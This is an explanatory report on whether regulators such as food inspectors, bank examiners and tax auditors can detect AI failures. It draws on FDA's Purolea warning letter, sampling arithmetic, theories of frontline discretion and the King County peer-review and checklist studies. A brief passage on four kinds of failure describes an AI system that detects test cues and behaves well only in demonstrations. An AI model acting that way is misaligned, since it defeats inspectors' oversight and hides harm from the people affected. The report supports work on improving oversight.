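# Can frontline regulators recognize AI failures they were never trained to see?

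## What frontline regulators do and why AI failures are hard to see

Frontline regulators are officials who inspect, examine or investigate regulated firms, in person or case by case, and decide what to record. They include food inspectors, bank examiners, tax auditors and aviation inspectors. They were trained to check kitchens, ledgers and aircraft, but many of the firms they visit now leave part of the work to artificial intelligence. Whether they can recognize AI failures that their training never covered depends first on what those failures look like to an inspector.

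From 28 to 30 October 2025, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Anyone walking in would have noticed some of the problems. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), lists insects, filth, leaves, clutter, and a loading-dock door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Other problems took some knowledge of drug law to recognize. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes and had shipped them without process validation, the proof that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should.

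The AI came up in conversation, when the owner told the investigators that she used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to write the firm's product specifications, procedures and production records. When the investigators pointed out the missing validation, she said she had not known about the requirement because the agent had never told her. FDA cited the firm for failing to review what the agents had written.

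The investigators could see the plant, the paperwork and that a validation study was missing, but not what the owner had asked the agent, what it had answered, or whether other small drug makers were relying on the same incomplete advice. FDA described no test of the agents. The investigators hardly needed one, because they already knew the rule the agent had left out, and an ordinary violation led them to the AI failure. If the agent had produced a validation protocol that looked complete but contained a subtle error, and the owner had been less talkative, the visit might have ended with no mention of AI.

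### What inspectors look at, and what they take on trust

For inspection purposes, an AI failure is harmful, unlawful or unsafe behavior by an AI system, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A miss is a failure that was present but that the inspector did not record. A miss does not imply that the inspector was at fault, since even a good inspector who reads 50 files out of 10,000 will miss most of what is wrong with the other 9,950.

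Choosing those 50 files takes discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide what to look at, how to interpret it and whether to act. Officials often have wide discretion over AI. Ofsted (2025), which inspects schools and children's services in England, does not require its inspectors to look for AI use and does not evaluate AI tools. It does not expect inspectors to understand how AI software works internally, just as they do not need to understand how a school's firewall is programmed. They judge the provider's decisions. If a local authority uses AI to summarize child protection conferences, an inspector may ask how the authority makes sure the summaries are accurate. But Ofsted does not require the inspector to ask, or require anyone to compare a summary with the minutes of the meeting.

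There is a decent case for this approach. A school inspector would probably learn nothing from reading source code, and Ofsted admits that it does not yet have the evidence to define good use of AI. The drawback is that much of what the inspector learns about the tool comes from the people who use it. England's health and social care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), works similarly. According to CQC's *GP mythbuster 109*, its assessors of family doctors' practices look for evidence of proper procurement, a hazard log, a responsible clinical safety officer, and audits or an incident log that show human oversight of the tool. These records about the system can reveal a careless practice, but they reveal a faulty tool only if somebody at the practice, or at the company that built it, has already found the fault and written it down.

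Much of this material is vendor explanation. A vendor is the company that builds or supplies the AI system under inspection, and a vendor explanation is any account from the system's maker or operator of how it works or why it failed. This includes documents, demonstrations, and a drug maker's remarks about what her AI agent never told her. It also includes reasons generated by a machine, which are easy to mistake for independent evidence. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the rejection. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, described car lenders whose credit models used, in some cases, more than a thousand variables. The lenders had a process for choosing which reasons to print in the letter but had never validated that it chose the right ones. An examiner who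 opened one of those files would have found a rejection with a reason attached, as required, but could not have told from the file whether the reason was true.

Some regulators can look beyond a provider's explanation of its system. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the EU market, can demand providers' data sets and source code as well as their documentation. This access is most useful to officials who know which kind of failure to look for.

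### Four kinds of AI failure

**Harm visible in a single case.** An inspector with ordinary professional knowledge can recognize some AI failures by reading the file. For example, an AI scribe, a program that turns a medical consultation into written notes, may record the wrong drug, or a triage tool may send a patient with chest pain to a pharmacy. Existing training carries over best to failures like these, which include the Purolea case. But the inspector needs something to compare the output with. If the practice kept no recording of the consultation, the scribe's wrong note may be the only account of it.

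**Harm visible only across many cases.** When a credit model turns down an applicant with a short credit history, the file looks reasonable. The problem appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions and finds that the model turns down one group far more often than another with no good business reason. CFPB examiners, working in teams with data scientists and software engineers, found disparities of this kind at credit card lenders through statistical analysis rather than by reading files. In the lenders' approvals and pricing, Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately negative outcomes compared with white applicants. The teams then used open-source tools to build alternative versions of the lenders' models. For most of the models, they found a version that appeared to reduce the disparity meaningfully while predicting about as well. This is good evidence that a public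 agency can catch such failures, but it doesn't show how often one does, because the bureau did not say how many lenders it examined or what its teams might have overlooked.

A common measure of such gaps is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* uses the same definition and also allows for tools that score people instead of selecting them. If a hiring tool selects 50% of the applicants in one group and 40% in another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally indicates adverse impact.

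How many files would an inspector need in order to detect this gap? The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap (5% significance) and catches a real gap of this size 80% of the time (80% power). For two groups of equal size, the number of files needed from each is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.5 − 0.4)²

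where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power, and 0.45 is the average of the two selection rates. This comes to about 390 files per group, or 780 in all. With 50 files per group, which is a lot of reading for one visit, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about one in six.

Small samples can also make an unbiased tool look biased. If the tool selects half of each group, a sample of 50 files from each will still produce an impact ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. An inspector who acted on a ratio from so few files would accuse a fair number of innocent firms. The remedy is to get the firm's complete decision data and calculate the ratio by computer, which takes minutes once somebody has the data, knows which group each applicant belongs to and knows what to compute.

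Recognizing this kind of failure also has to be somebody's job, and in the United States the legal basis for that work has shifted. It rests on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended that. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In lending, the change has already happened. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the bureau no longer uses disparate impact in its supervision and instead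 looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, under a new rule in force since 21 July 2026. The statistical tests that CFPB teams ran a few years ago would give the same numbers today, but a federal lending examiner could no longer record a disparate-impact violation based on them.

**Rare or intermittent harm.** Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 cases, at random, and an inspector checks 50. The chance that at least one failure is among them is

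1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. For a 95% chance of finding even one, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 cases (the n for which 0.999^n = 0.05). A clean result from 50 files is weak evidence in any event, since it is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. And this all assumes that the inspector recognizes the failure on sight. A complete download of the data helps less here than with the hiring tool, because someone still has to judge whether each output was right.

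As a system improves, inspecting a sample of its files becomes less likely to reveal a failure. If the vendor brings the failure rate down to one in 10,000, 50 files have only a 0.5% chance of containing a failure, but a system that handles a million cases a year will still produce a hundred. The odds improve if complaints point the inspector to a batch of files in which one in 50 is bad, because checking 50 of those gives a 64% chance of finding at least one. But complaints and incident logs contain only what somebody has noticed, and CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* warns that AI mistakes can be difficult to spot, sometimes until people have already come to harm.

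Failures can also cluster in time or place. If an update in July introduces a fault, files from the spring will not reveal it, however many an inspector reads. Performance can also vary by setting. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. By late 2025, with newer models and better oversight tools, the agent did much better than before in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. An inspector who had visited only the first site would have seen a shop that mostly worked. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that intermittent oversight does not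 equip regulators to deal with agents. The arithmetic supports their argument for failures that come and go, but the argument is weaker where one wrong output on file is enough to reveal the problem.

**Behavior that differs under test.** A firm might demonstrate its system to an inspector with settings it does not use on customers. Or the model might behave differently when it detects cues that distinguish test cases from ordinary ones, even if no one at the firm intended this. Suppose a system fails in one out of ten ordinary cases but never in a demonstration. Checking 50 ordinary files would almost certainly expose the problem, but an inspector could watch 3,000 demonstrations without seeing a failure. The inspector needs records of live use, or tests that look just like live use, rather than more demonstrations.

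A system can fail in several of these ways at once, and an inspector who rules out one learns little about the others.

### The detection chain

Getting hold of the right file is only the start. To be caught, a failure has to come before an official, who then has to notice it, recognize it as a failure and act on it, at the least by recording it. These four steps make up the detection chain, and the chance that an inspection catches the failure is their product:

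P(caught) = P(comes before an official) × P(noticed) × P(recognized) × P(acted on)

Each probability is conditional on the step before, so that P(recognized), for instance, is the chance that an official who has noticed something odd understands that it is a failure. Nobody has measured all four for AI inspections. With invented numbers, purely for illustration:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105

The inspection catches about 10% of failures, even though no single step is worse than a coin toss. Now suppose the agency sends its inspectors on an excellent course, which lifts recognition from 0.5 to 0.8:

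0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

The course raises detections by 60%, to about 17% of failures, so five in six still get through. Even perfect recognition would bring the total only to 21%, because the other three steps limit it. For the system that fails once in 1,000 cases, where 50 files give the first step a probability of only 0.05, the course would raise the total from about 1% to under 2%.

The chain leaves out several factors. Training may improve the first step as well as recognition, because an inspector who has learned what a biased hiring tool looks like may also start asking for the complete data. Repeat visits also help. If five inspections each had an independent 10.5% chance of catching the same failure, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 43%. In practice, though, inspectors from one agency have taken the same courses and use the same checklist, so later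 inspectors may well miss what the first one missed. The formula also does not account for false alarms, which an agency can easily increase by telling its staff to be suspicious of everything.

Ideally, a study would give working inspectors AI systems with known faults and count how many faults they find. Few studies come close, so the evidence on each step comes mostly from neighboring fields. Theories of discretion predict what officials choose to examine and when they choose to act. Field experiments and inspection records, some from paired inspections in which two inspectors judge the same premises independently, show how much checklists, workload and experience change what inspectors record. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how often people notice things they don't expect. The evidence on AI itself includes audits of agencies that have tried to enforce AI rules, reports of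 individual investigations, and the agencies' own accounts of their staff and training. Tax, food and aviation regulators also have long experience with specialist units, whose technical experts advise general inspectors or take over difficult cases. These units depend on referrals from general inspectors, who have no reason to refer a case if they have noticed nothing odd.

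## What theories of frontline discretion predict

Research on the discretion of frontline officials began decades before those officials encountered AI systems. Most of it concerns police officers, teachers and welfare workers, and a smaller part concerns inspectors. It is relevant to AI because it describes what people do when they have too little time and unclear goals, which is roughly the position of an inspector whose agency has just added AI to the list of things to check. It supports the prediction that inspectors will fall back on paperwork, but also the conflicting prediction that experienced inspectors will sense problems anyway.

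### Too much work and too little time

Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that frontline officials in effect make public policy. A legislature may write the rule, but individual police officers, judges and caseworkers decide how each citizen is treated, and the policy is the sum of those decisions.

Agencies cannot abolish this freedom, because some situations are too complicated for written instructions. Adding more rules does little to limit it. A police officer cannot make an arrest for every infraction, and so has to choose which ones to act on. Lipsky mentions federal civil-rights compliance officers, who had so many duties and so few resources that they were free to set their own priorities. An inspector who has to check a kitchen, the fire doors, the staffing records and now a chatbot is in a similar position.

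In Lipsky's account, extra staff bring no lasting relief, because demand for a public service grows to meet the supply. Most officials still try to do a good job, but the job as officially described is impossible. They cope by rationing their attention, settling for a narrower idea of the job, and sorting people into a few familiar types with a standard treatment for each.

The rationing can be inventive. Housing inspectors in Boston had to try repeatedly to reach tenants who had complained. Some got good at telephoning when the tenant was likely to be out, or at turning up late for appointments. They could drop the case after three visits with nobody at home.

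Performance statistics encourage this. An agency can't easily measure safety or fairness, so it counts visits, arrests or closed cases, and its staff adjust their work to those counts. Lipsky points out that housing inspectors can look more productive by spending less time on each visit and lowering their standards. Suppose an inspector makes one visit a day and decides that one firm in ten has an AI system worth two extra days of investigation. Ten visits now take 12 days, so the inspector's daily count falls by a sixth. If the extra investigation turns up nothing to record, the statistics show only the drop in visits.

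Lipsky also thought that the need to cope "acts as a barrier to anomalous information". Officials depend on routines to get through the day, and facts that don't fit threaten those routines. An AI failure of a kind nobody at the agency has seen before would be an extreme case of anomalous information.

Lipsky's account of rationing time should apply to inspectors more directly than his account of controlling clients. He wrote mainly about poor people who had nowhere else to go for schooling, welfare or legal help, whereas a regulated company has lawyers and can push back. The people harmed by the company's AI may never meet the inspector. Lipsky built his theory from observation and other people's studies, and he gives no figure for how much detection an agency loses when it doubles the caseload. It may be possible to estimate that loss from inspection records.

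### What a supervisor can check

James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted agencies by whether managers can observe the work their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| Type of agency | Work visible? | Results visible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A school or a police patrol |

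A general in peacetime can watch soldiers drill but cannot know whether the army would win a battle, while a general at war cannot watch every soldier but soon learns which side holds the hill. *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic* (Carpenter, 2020) describes Wilson's method as grouping the agencies he had observed and then deducing the incentives and styles each group would have.

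By the same method, AI inspection looks mostly procedural. A supervisor can see whether the inspector filled in the form and asked for the hazard log. Nobody can see the harm from a biased model the inspector passed unless it surfaces later in some other way. Wilson argued that managers in procedural agencies care a great deal about how staff do their work because they can't observe the results. An inspector in such an agency gets no credit for an unrecorded suspicion and little blame for a miss, but can get into trouble for skipping a step.

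In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described what happened after American legislators imposed detailed, strictly enforced rules to keep inspectors from getting too cozy with industry. A general rule never fits every site, so an inspector who applies it literally will cite harmless deviations and have nothing to cite when a real hazard falls outside the rules. Firms then become resentful and stop volunteering information. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted more than 4,000 general standards in its first year. In 1978 it revoked 982 of them after concluding that they were irrelevant to safety.

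Better rules would have solved only part of the problem. Critics of OSHA also argued that most accidents involve brief lapses in safe practice, which an inspector could catch only by being there constantly (McCaffrey 1984, *Decentralizing Occupational Health and Safety Regulation*). An AI system that fails only occasionally presents the same difficulty.

### When the official is unsure

Tax auditors are probably more like AI inspectors than teachers are, because they examine businesses that know much more about their own affairs than the auditor does. For *How to prove, how to interpret and what to do?* (2017), Nadine Raaphorst interviewed 17 Dutch tax officials who audit small and medium-sized firms and analyzed 37 of their stories about difficult cases. Ten of the officials had more than 30 years' service.

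In four of the stories, the official lacked proof of the facts but usually had a fairly firm idea of what had happened. In 12, the facts were clear enough, but the official had trouble interpreting the standard because it was vague or clashed with their sense of fairness. The other 21 were about action. An entrepreneur shouted, a negotiation went wrong or the usual way of working broke down, and the official had to improvise to stay in control.

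Several of the stories have close parallels in AI. In complex cases, officials needed the firm's own adviser to explain the business to them, and one noted that the firm pays the adviser very well. An inspector who relies on a vendor's explanation of an AI system has the same problem. Another official saw no point in proving a case with a mathematical formula that the entrepreneur couldn't follow. An inspector who shares that view might not use statistical tests of bias, which may be the only evidence available. A third worried about advisers from a large accounting firm, who ignored the substance and looked for procedural errors that could get the correction overturned in court.

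Officials who recognized a violation still had to decide what to do about it. One found an employment agency classified in the wrong sector, an error worth about €120,000 a year to the firm. The official could have corrected four years of it, but feared that this would bankrupt a business with 500 workers. Afterwards, the official thought the tax administration had favored the firm.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of uncertainty is, because Raaphorst asked for difficult situations and the officials chose which ones to describe. The interviews also almost necessarily leave out misses, because officials can't describe a fraud they never noticed.

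### The paperwork prediction

Taken together, these accounts predict how an AI failure would get lost at each link of the detection chain.

**Coming before an official.** A central office at the Dutch tax administration selects cases for audit based on predefined risks. If an inspectorate does the same without listing AI as a risk, an AI failure will reach an inspector only by accident or through a complaint. Complaints take time, and the Boston inspectors had found a way to avoid them.

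**Noticing.** On site, overloaded inspectors are likely to favor checks that are quick and easy to defend. They can establish in minutes whether a document exists, and anyone who opens the file later can verify the answer. Finding out whether the document is true may take weeks. Inspectors would therefore be expected to notice missing hazard logs far more often than wrong ones. Similarly, an inspector who checks only that a rejection letter gives a reason would pass a letter whose reason is false.

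**Recognition.** These theories predict that officials will fit unfamiliar harms into familiar categories. They would record a triage tool that sends patients to the wrong place as a staff training problem, and an AI scribe that invents a symptom as poor record-keeping. This isn't always a mistake. FDA's citation of Purolea under ordinary drug law was sound. But the category determines what the agency can count afterwards. If a hundred inspectors each write "poor record-keeping", headquarters won't learn that the same scribe was behind all hundred cases.

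An inspector can also avoid having to judge whether an AI system has failed. Lipsky describes officials who "rubber-stamp" someone else's judgment or refer the case onward instead of judging it themselves. With AI, the judgment they rubber-stamp will often be the vendor's certificate.

Regulators who suspect that a model has failed are tempted to cite the firm for missing paperwork or close the case. They can prove a paperwork violation by showing that a document is missing, but a suspicion about a model needs data, an analyst and a supervisor willing to defend the result against the firm's lawyers. The complainant may never find out which option the regulator chose. In Lipsky's account of housing inspectors, tenants saw the inspector visit, but the inspector decided back at the office whether to take legal action and did not have to leave the tenant a copy of the report that recorded the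 decision.

### The case for the hunch

Lipsky himself gives one of the better reasons to doubt this. Agencies leave officials discretion because no instructions can cover everything they will meet, and new AI failures are a very good example. An inspector on site can ask about a failure that first appeared in 2026, even though a checklist from 2024 could not include it.

An inspector can also recognize that a system did harm without knowing why it failed. For example, an inspector who finds a doubled dose on a care home resident's chart can record the harm without knowing its cause. The cause matters for repairing the system, and perhaps for deciding who is liable.

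One of Raaphorst's tax officials strongly suspected, before having proof, that the owner of a hospitality business was hiding part of the turnover. The official traced an order from the customer through the staff to the cash register, looking for the point where it could have gone wrong. The official could also compare the business's profits with those of similar businesses and ask third parties. The official didn't need to know how the cash register worked inside to do any of this. An inspector could follow a loan application through an AI system in much the same way, asking the staff at each stage what would happen if the output were wrong.

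Discretion also gives inspectors time to listen. A tenant can describe a strange refusal without knowing how a screening algorithm works, and five tenants with the same story give the inspector a lead that no hazard log contains. Bardach and Kagan thought that good inspectors also learn more from the firm, because managers talk more freely to someone who overlooks trivial violations. Managers do sometimes volunteer information, as Purolea's owner did when she brought up the AI agents.

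If this is right, tighter checklists would make AI inspection worse, because they would take time from the experienced people most likely to catch something new. Researchers have tested a version of this idea on pollution inspectors in India.

But officials only get a hunch when something looks odd, and a biased credit model produces thousands of files that each look reasonable. Hunches can also be wrong. Raaphorst argues in *Uncertainty in Bureaucracy* that signals about a case have no fixed meaning for officials, who build convincing stories out of incomplete information. A vague answer about an AI system could come from a manager who is hiding a failure or from one who never understood the system.

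### Officials who use AI

Most recent research on AI and discretion is about officials who use AI in their own decisions, and hardly any of it is about officials who inspect AI used by others.

Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion between levels of an agency instead of simply adding or removing it. One of their examples is SALER, a system that warns officials in the Spanish region of Valencia about possible irregularities in public procurement. Officials can override an alert, but someone has to decide what the system counts as irregular, and that decision affects which contracts officials notice. An inspectorate that used such a tool to choose its visits would move discretion over what gets inspected away from its inspectors.

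The evidence on whether people who work with algorithms can spot the algorithms' errors is mixed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people interact with algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. This counts only partly against the hunch, because Green means oversight at the moment when an algorithm produces a decision. An inspector arrives later, can compare many decisions, and may know how some of them turned out.

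*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year study of a child welfare agency, found caseworkers doing extra "repair work" to make up for faulty algorithms, while short of time and under pressure from the organization. The paper also cites research on call screeners who knew very little about how their risk-scoring tool worked but judged it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. So people can notice that a system is misbehaving without understanding it, at least when they use it every day. A visiting inspector lacks that experience but can draw on the staff's by asking what they have learned to work around, although the paperwork prediction is that a busy inspector won't ask.

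### What would separate the two predictions

Ordinary inspection results cannot show which prediction is correct, because under both, inspectors would cite a firm whose system is doing harm and whose documents are missing. The predictions differ when a harmful system's documents are in order or a harmless system's documents are missing.

An experiment could use test systems with known faults to create all four combinations of harmful or harmless systems with good or bad paperwork, and have pairs of inspectors judge each system independently. The harm should be visible in ordinary case files or in a complaint, since a hunch can't detect a fault that only statistics can reveal. If the paperwork prediction is right, citations will depend on the documents, and harmful systems with good paperwork will escape citation about as often as harmless systems with good paperwork. If the hunch prediction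 is right, citations will depend on the harm.

Suppose inspectors cite 15% of the harmless systems whose papers are in order. If their hunches work well, they might cite 40% of the harmful systems with equally good papers. By the formula used for the hiring tool, an agency would need about 49 inspections of each kind of system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if the same few inspectors made all the visits. A medium-sized agency could carry out that many inspections.

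The experimenters could also vary the workload and compare newcomers with veterans. If the hunch account is right, veterans should be better at catching harm when the paperwork is in order. Lipsky gives less reason to expect this. He thought it unclear whether experience makes officials better at the job, and veterans have had longer to perfect their routines. Heavier caseloads should reduce detection on either account, but if the paperwork prediction is right, inspectors under pressure will stop looking for harm well before they stop checking documents.

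The experimenters would also have to interview the inspectors after each visit, before telling them the answer, because an inspector who noticed the harm but didn't report it leaves the same record as one who missed it. Training might help an inspector who missed the harm, but one who noticed it and kept quiet probably needs more time, or a supervisor who will back an awkward case.

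## Field experiments with peer review, checklists and inspectors' discretion

No published experiment seems to have given inspectors faulty AI systems in this way. Researchers have, however, changed how food inspectors work at the health department of Seattle and King County, Washington, and how pollution inspectors work at a state regulator in India, and measured the effect on what they find. These inspectors all knew which violations they were looking for, so the results apply more directly to known faults than to AI failures that nobody has listed yet.

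### The King County peer-review trial

King County's inspectors mostly work alone and cover about 11,000 food businesses. In 2014 the county was planning to post safety ratings at restaurants, but its staff doubted that inspections were consistent enough to support the ratings. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias 2019) describes the trial that followed. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, led the project, so they are not neutral observers.

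In the experiment, half the inspectors were randomly assigned to peer review, while the other half carried on as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. Under the ground rules in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017), pairs visited full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading. Each inspector scored the restaurant separately before the two compared answers. The group also met every week to discuss items that pairs had scored differently, and the county wrote guidance and training on the most confusing ones.

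In 60% of the joint inspections, the two inspectors cited major violations differently. They had seen the same kitchen at the same time, so a change in the kitchen can't explain the difference, nor can scheduling effects like those Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*. According to Ho, two inspectors in one restaurant disagreed about whether to cite a Caesar salad dressing made with raw eggs.

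The 60% figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts an inspection as a disagreement if the pair differed on even one major item. The score sheet had 52 items, roughly half of them major. If disagreements on 26 items were independent, a disagreement rate of only 3.5% per item would be enough to produce the result:

1 − (1 − 0.035)^26 ≈ 0.60

But violations are also rare, so disagreement in even 3.5% of visits can be a lot. If two inspectors each cite an item in 4% of visits and disagree in 3.5%, both cite it in only 2.25%. The second inspector would then confirm just 56% of the first inspector's citations.

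Much of the disagreement was probably about what to write down. According to the county's own account, Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), inspectors generally agreed on the risks in a restaurant but documented them differently. Ho reports that they also differed on how serious a risk was and how the code applied to it. In terms of the detection chain, the two inspectors had mostly noticed the same things but disagreed on whether those things were violations and whether to record them.

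The trial's main result comes from inspections that the inspectors later did alone. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) compared more than 28,000 of these inspections across the two groups and found that peer review increased the number of violations detected and scored by 17 to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything. Their results moved closer to those of their stricter colleagues, which made results more consistent across inspectors.

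### Why training alone does not explain the increase

Members of the peer-review group watched a colleague work, knew that a colleague would see their scores, had to defend their judgments, attended weekly discussions and received new guidance. The control group had none of this. The trial therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not how much training or any other part contributed.

Inspectors had also disagreed a lot despite their ordinary training. By Elias's figures, they were already getting about 40 hours of training a year, plus 48 hours of standardization and quality assurance. The training in the trial covered better-chosen topics because the paired inspections had shown where inspectors disagreed. The sessions were also less like lectures, since staff worked in teams to judge photographs from the field.

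The reluctant inspectors may not have learned much about food safety. Some may have already recognized violations but preferred to talk to the manager about them. The owner of a fast-food chain told Ho and Elias that inspectors had often been "only verbally coaching" his restaurants. A few days with a stricter colleague could persuade such an inspector that writing violations down was normal, which would raise P(acted on) without changing P(recognized).

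A trial with four groups could separate these explanations. One group would do paired inspections, another would attend the training sessions, a third would do both and the last would do neither. This would require a larger agency than King County, which had nearly 40 food inspectors a decade before the trial. Ho analyzed 28,000 inspections, but he randomized inspectors, probably a few dozen, so a handful of unusual ones could have affected the result.

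No one had a record of the actual violations to check the citations against, so more citations are an improvement only if the inspectors had been citing too few. They probably had been. King County's inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while FDA inspectors observed them in 76% of visits in a separate survey. The two groups probably visited different premises, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Experiments on peer review in science have a similar weakness. Boudreau concludes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that they show changes in reviewers' behavior more clearly than improvements in their judgment.

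The county kept peer review and extended it to all its food inspectors, who now do it monthly or every other month. Elias estimates that this raises the time inspectors spend on professional development from 7% to 9% of their year. It is not known whether this lighter version has the same 17 to 19% effect.

Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more lenient. The county introduced the ratings in phases from 2017, and independent contractors visited restaurants to observe risky practices without reporting them to the operators. After 18 months the contractors found no appreciable change in these practices, yet the county's inspectors were citing fewer critical violations. An inspector may hesitate to write a citation that will lower the rating in a restaurant's window, and might hesitate more over an AI finding that could force a bank to withdraw its lending model.

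### What a second inspector adds

Paired inspection can also give an agency a rough estimate of its misses. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If the first inspector finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two inspectors independently examine the same set of AI systems. The first records 20 faults, the second records 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second inspector found half of the faults the first recorded, so the second list probably contains about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five are on neither list.

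This method works only if the inspectors miss faults independently and every fault is about equally easy to find. Shared training leads them to miss the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. If neither inspector has learned to recognize a kind of failure, such as disparate impact in a credit model, both will miss it and the method will give no sign of it.

The most useful thing inspectors learned from each other may have been where to look. Ray Solis, who had been an inspector for 18 years, routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak at several venues. Three inspectors said they had picked this up from him. An inspector who opens the slicer can find problems that are not on any list, and so can one who asks a clinic to play the recording behind an AI-written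 note. But this evidence is anecdotal, and Ho and Elias did not measure whether the habit led anyone to a new kind of hazard.

Pairing helps less with rare failures. For the system that fails once in 1,000 cases, two inspectors who read the same 50 files have a 5% chance of seeing a failure, the same as one inspector. If they each read a different 50 files, the chance rises to 9.5%, but they can no longer compare judgments. An agency might have pairs read the same files until it knows how closely its inspectors agree, and then split the files.

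Someone with different knowledge could see what two colleagues would both miss. Ho and Ouellette provide some experimental evidence on this in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, which reports a randomized experiment in which 336 scientific experts agreed to comment on US patent applications. The comments affected what examiners did, but the results were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier writers had predicted. Outside experts are probably still worth having for AI, since general inspectors know less about AI than patent examiners know about their own subjects. The experiment suggests that an agency should expect to pay these experts and should test whether its staff use their advice.

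### A checklist for half the violations

Checklists are a cheaper remedy. Atul Gawande, a surgeon, made a popular case for them in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), and other writers soon recommended them for police, judges and regulators. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman found 79 earlier studies of checklists, none of which dealt with law or regulation. Of these, 68 were about healthcare, ten about software and one about scuba diving.

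In the best-known healthcare study, complications fell from 11% of operations to 7% at eight hospitals after surgeons began using a checklist. But the hospitals had applied to take part, and the checklist came with presentations, data on past failures and a lot of attention from management. Any of these might have reduced complications.

King County had accidentally created a cleaner test. Before 2005, inspectors wrote down the violations they had seen from memory. On a new score sheet, they then had to mark every major item as in or out of compliance, but they still recorded minor items from memory. The county paused regular inspections for more than five months to train staff on new rules, but gave no training on the checklist or on rules that had not changed.

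Ho and colleagues studied 15 violations that the revision left unchanged, using 95,087 inspections from 2001 to 2009 by 37 inspectors who had worked in both periods. They compared the change in citations for major violations with the change for minor ones, a method called difference-in-differences. If restaurants had become dirtier after 2005, or inspectors stricter, citations should have risen for both kinds, whereas if the checklist had helped, citations for major violations should have risen relative to minor ones. The analysis also allowed for some inspectors being stricter, and some restaurants dirtier, than others.

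| Violations | What changed in 2005 | Cited before | Cited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major items | Inspectors had to mark each one | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Minor items | Nothing | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Food safety training for all employees | Became a major item, near the top of the sheet | 7.5% | 11.0% |

The checklist made no detectable difference on average, and it did not make inspectors more consistent with one another.

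Citations for the training item, by contrast, rose by nearly half. The rule had not changed, but the county had reclassified it from minor to major and moved it from near the bottom of the score sheet to second place. After adjusting for other changes, Ho and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 percentage points. They attribute it to salience, because the item had become more prominent and seemed more important. However, this is a single item, and it went onto the checklist at the same time, so the effects of the checklist and the score sheet changes may have combined.

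Food-worker training is also an odd item to have made prominent. Ho and colleagues found six other large US metropolitan areas that required training for all food workers, none of which treated a lapse as critical. The evidence that such training changes how people handle food is mixed. The county may have become better at detecting something that matters relatively little, while leaving inspectors less time for other things. An agency that puts "Does the firm have an AI policy?" at the top of its form could easily do the same. Inspectors would probably report more missing policies, and the agency might mistake this for progress in detecting AI failures.

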